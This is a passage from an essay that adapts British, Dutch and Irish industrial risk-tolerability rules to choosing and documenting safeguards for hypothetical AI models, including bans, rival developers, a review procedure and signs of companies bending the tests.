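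| Dutch rule, yearly frequency allowed by individual limit | 10 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Dutch rule, frequency allowed by steep line | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Dutch rule, frequency at economic optimum | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Strictest Dutch criterion | Economic | Mass deaths | Mass deaths |
| Weighted benefit-cost ratio, γ = 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 29 |
| Bought with $25 million, ordinary test | Yes | No | Yes |
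| Bought with $25 million, British or Dutch, largest excess first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bought with $25 million, weighted test | Yes | No | Yes |

C's safeguard is bought under every method, so a team could fund it without choosing a method. The choice affects only whether the next money goes to A or B.

The British and Dutch methods agree here, but they would disagree under the neutral line. The Dutch rule would then require no action on B, because doing nothing is the economic optimum, while a British inspector who used a factor of 3 would still require the safeguard. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* discusses this conflict between gross disproportion and an ordinary cost-benefit test.

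The weighted result depends on whether the team can keep unspent money. At γ = 1.2, B's safeguard has a slightly larger weighted benefit than A's, about $36 million against $34 million, but it costs twice as much. The team buys A's because it values the $10 million left over. If it had to spend that money or lose it, B's would be the better choice. Spending rules like this probably change safety decisions often, although they are a poor reason to do so.

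### When the safeguard is not enough

With its safeguard, B causes a disaster once in 10,000 years, exactly the rate the steep line allows. C's safeguard lowers its rate to once in 10 million years, but the line allows only one disaster in 10 billion years. C's rate is still 1,000 times the limit, and the team has no other safeguards to buy.

The regulator could forbid the activity. HSE found relatively few cases where British health and safety law had done so. One ban covered 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. Another covered certain lead glazes in pottery, which poisoned workers until manufacturers developed safer ones. In both cases industry had alternatives, which made the bans much cheaper. A ban on an AI model would likewise cost little if a safer model could do the same work.

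For C, regulators could ban the model instead of letting it continue under the safeguard. A ban would save the safeguard's $5 million cost and prevent the remaining 0.1 expected deaths a year, valued at $1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test therefore favours a ban only if the model is worth less than $6 million a year to its users. This threshold rises to about $21 million with γ at 1.2, and to about $1 trillion with γ at 2. Regulators who endorse the steep line but say they would never forbid a useful model over C are being inconsistent.

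A ban may also come too late. HSE notes that a hazard that is already widespread, such as asbestos in old buildings, has to be cleaned up as well as banned. The regulator has the same problem once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, and better detection of epidemics may then do more to reduce harm than the ban.

A second possibility is to restrict the activity until it meets the limit. With its safeguard in place, C would comply if the toll fell from a million to about 32,000, or if the toll and the frequency each fell tenfold. Faster vaccines might reduce the toll, and limiting the model to vetted laboratories might reduce the frequency. Neither reduction would be easy to demonstrate, but this option is worth considering first because it keeps much of the benefit and reduces the danger itself.

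The regulator could instead accept the breach for stated exceptional reasons. HSE's example is emergency crews, who may face an otherwise intolerable risk for a short time while saving lives. The Irish regulator decides case by case and mentions "over-riding national interest" as a possible ground, but that phrase could cover almost anything an AI company wanted to do. An exception for C would be more convincing if it were narrow and expired on a fixed date. For example, it could let health agencies use the model during an epidemic. The $5 million safeguard should stay in place throughout.

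Finally, the regulator could decide that the limit is wrong. HSE calls its criteria guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and the Dutch review their flood standards every 12 years. The steep line could reasonably be revised, because nobody can show that an event happens less than once in 10 billion years. But a change made for C would affect every other hazard. Raising the whole line a thousandfold would allow C, but would also allow a thousand-death disaster every ten years. Keeping the line's height but reducing its slope from 2 to 1.5 would allow C with its safeguard, but would also allow B without one. Ending the line at 10,000 deaths, with another rule for larger disasters, would leave B's limit unchanged.

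### Rivals who would carry on

A company told to withdraw its model may reply that a rival will keep selling a similar one. Suppose two developers each sell a model with hazard C, and 80% of the attackers one company stops would succeed with the other's model instead.

If only one company adds the safeguard, it blocks 90% of the attackers using that company's model, but most of them switch to the other company's model. The safeguard then prevents 0.18 expected deaths a year, instead of the 0.9 it would prevent if nobody switched, and its benefit-cost ratio drops from 1.8 to 0.36. Even withdrawing the model would prevent only 0.2 expected deaths a year. If both companies add the safeguard, attackers can't avoid it by switching, so it prevents 1.8 expected deaths a year for $10 million, and the ratio returns to 1.8.

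The rival's presence therefore weakens the case for one company adding a safeguard or withdrawing on its own, but not the case for a rule that binds both companies. It also reduces what honest customers would lose if the company withdrew, because they can switch to the rival too.

Existing safety rules give a company little room to justify its decisions by pointing to its rivals' behaviour. HSE accepts that a safeguard may transfer risk to other people, and tells operators to count the added risk only as far as they control it, and no company controls what a competitor sells. The Irish regulator requires an assessment of the combined risk when two or more petroleum operations can affect the same members of the public. A regulator taking the same approach to AI would compare the combined risk from both models with the steep line. If one company withdrew, it would no longer add to the risk,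 but the total would be 18,000 times the limit and the public would be only slightly safer.

The 80% is also the company's own estimate, and the company has an incentive to make it high. A regulator should ask for evidence, such as tests of whether the rival's model gives the same help.

### A procedure for choosing safeguards

The steps below adapt the Irish regulator's procedure for a team choosing AI safeguards. The team should keep a written record of each step for a reviewer who was not involved.

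1. Draw the system's boundary. Decide which models, versions, users and countries the assessment covers, and whether it includes rivals' models that threaten the same people. The record states the boundary, who chose it and what they left out.

2. Fix the limit. Choose the line, where it stops, and whether to compare it with the mean, the median or a high percentile of the risk estimate. The record names the limit's author and gives the reasons and the date, which should be earlier than the date of any risk estimate.

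3. Estimate the F-N curve. The record contains the scenarios, the source of each probability, and a low, a central and a high curve. If the estimate is too uncertain to compare with the limit, the Irish regulator expects cautious assumptions, an account of what is unknown and, where appropriate, proposals for finding out.

4. List the safeguards. Start with ways to remove the hazard, then ways to replace it with something safer, control it, limit the damage and respond to an emergency. The record gives each safeguard's cost and its effect on every hazard. It also lists the safeguards the team rejected and why, because a change in circumstances may make one of them necessary.

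5. Rank the safeguards under both tests. Make one list by benefit-cost ratio and another with breaches first. The record shows what each list would cost and how many deaths it would prevent, which for A, B and C is 3.4 a year against 1.8. It should also show which errors would change the order. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. B's safeguard costs 2.2 times its benefit, so an error of that size could reverse the verdict on it.

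6. Decide, and explain any departure from the rankings. The record names the person who approved the decision. If a breach remains, it also gives the reason, the temporary measures and the date on which permission ends.

7. Say what would reopen the decision. Dutch law sets two values for each flood defence: a maximum flood probability, and a stricter alert value at which the manager must inform the minister and can start preparing repairs. An AI developer could likewise set an alert at a third of its limit, so that it has time to act before a breach. The record gives the alert level and the next review date. Twelve years between reviews may suit a dike, but an AI model may need one before every major release.

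A small team can do most of this in a few pages for a minor hazard. HSE does not expect a detailed cost-benefit analysis for many decisions and often accepts a simple comparison instead. The more people a hazard could kill, the more thorough the record should be.

### Signs of misuse

Both tests are easy to bend, and a reviewer can often tell from the records. These are the main things to look for:

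- Somebody set or loosened the limit after seeing the risk estimate. The dates from steps 2 and 3 should settle this.

- A company uses a cost-benefit analysis to excuse a breach. If the only reason for leaving B over the line is that its safeguard has a ratio of 0.45, the company has replaced the limit with the cost-benefit test.

- The estimate is a single figure with no range. For C, "one in a million" could hide a tenfold lower frequency, at which its safeguard would fail the ordinary cost-benefit test.

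- The assessor has mixed up different kinds of risk. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, found engineers who thought that if one person may face a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten people may face only 1 in a million. The limit on individual risk does not change with the number of people exposed. They also saw confusion between one accident scenario and a whole site, which can make a dangerous site look safe if the assessor holds each scenario separately to the limit for the total.

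- The company has cut the hazard into many small scenarios, each of which looks harmless. The Irish regulator calls this "salami slicing". It suggests that an assessor who needs more than about six scenarios should move to a full quantitative analysis.

- The safeguard's price looks padded. HSE tells inspectors to reject "gold plating", and the Irish regulator wants to see the result with and without lost production. For an AI company, the equivalent is to show whether the safeguard fails only because of the revenue lost to a later launch, and whether the company could have added it earlier in development.

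- A short working life makes the safeguard look poor value. The Irish regulator asks for the calculation with several different lifetimes. A developer may truthfully say that it will retire a model in six months, but if the next model carries the same hazard and can use the same safeguard, six months is the wrong period.

- The company removed a safeguard and now argues that restoring it would cost too much. The Irish regulator calls this "reverse ALARP" and does not accept it unless the original reason for the safeguard has gone. A competitor's decision to drop its own safeguard would not count as such a reason.

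Stanley and colleagues warn that too strict a target can also make a company buy an expensive protection system it doesn't need. A reviewer should therefore question a safeguard that a company bought because it misread a limit as readily as one it refused.
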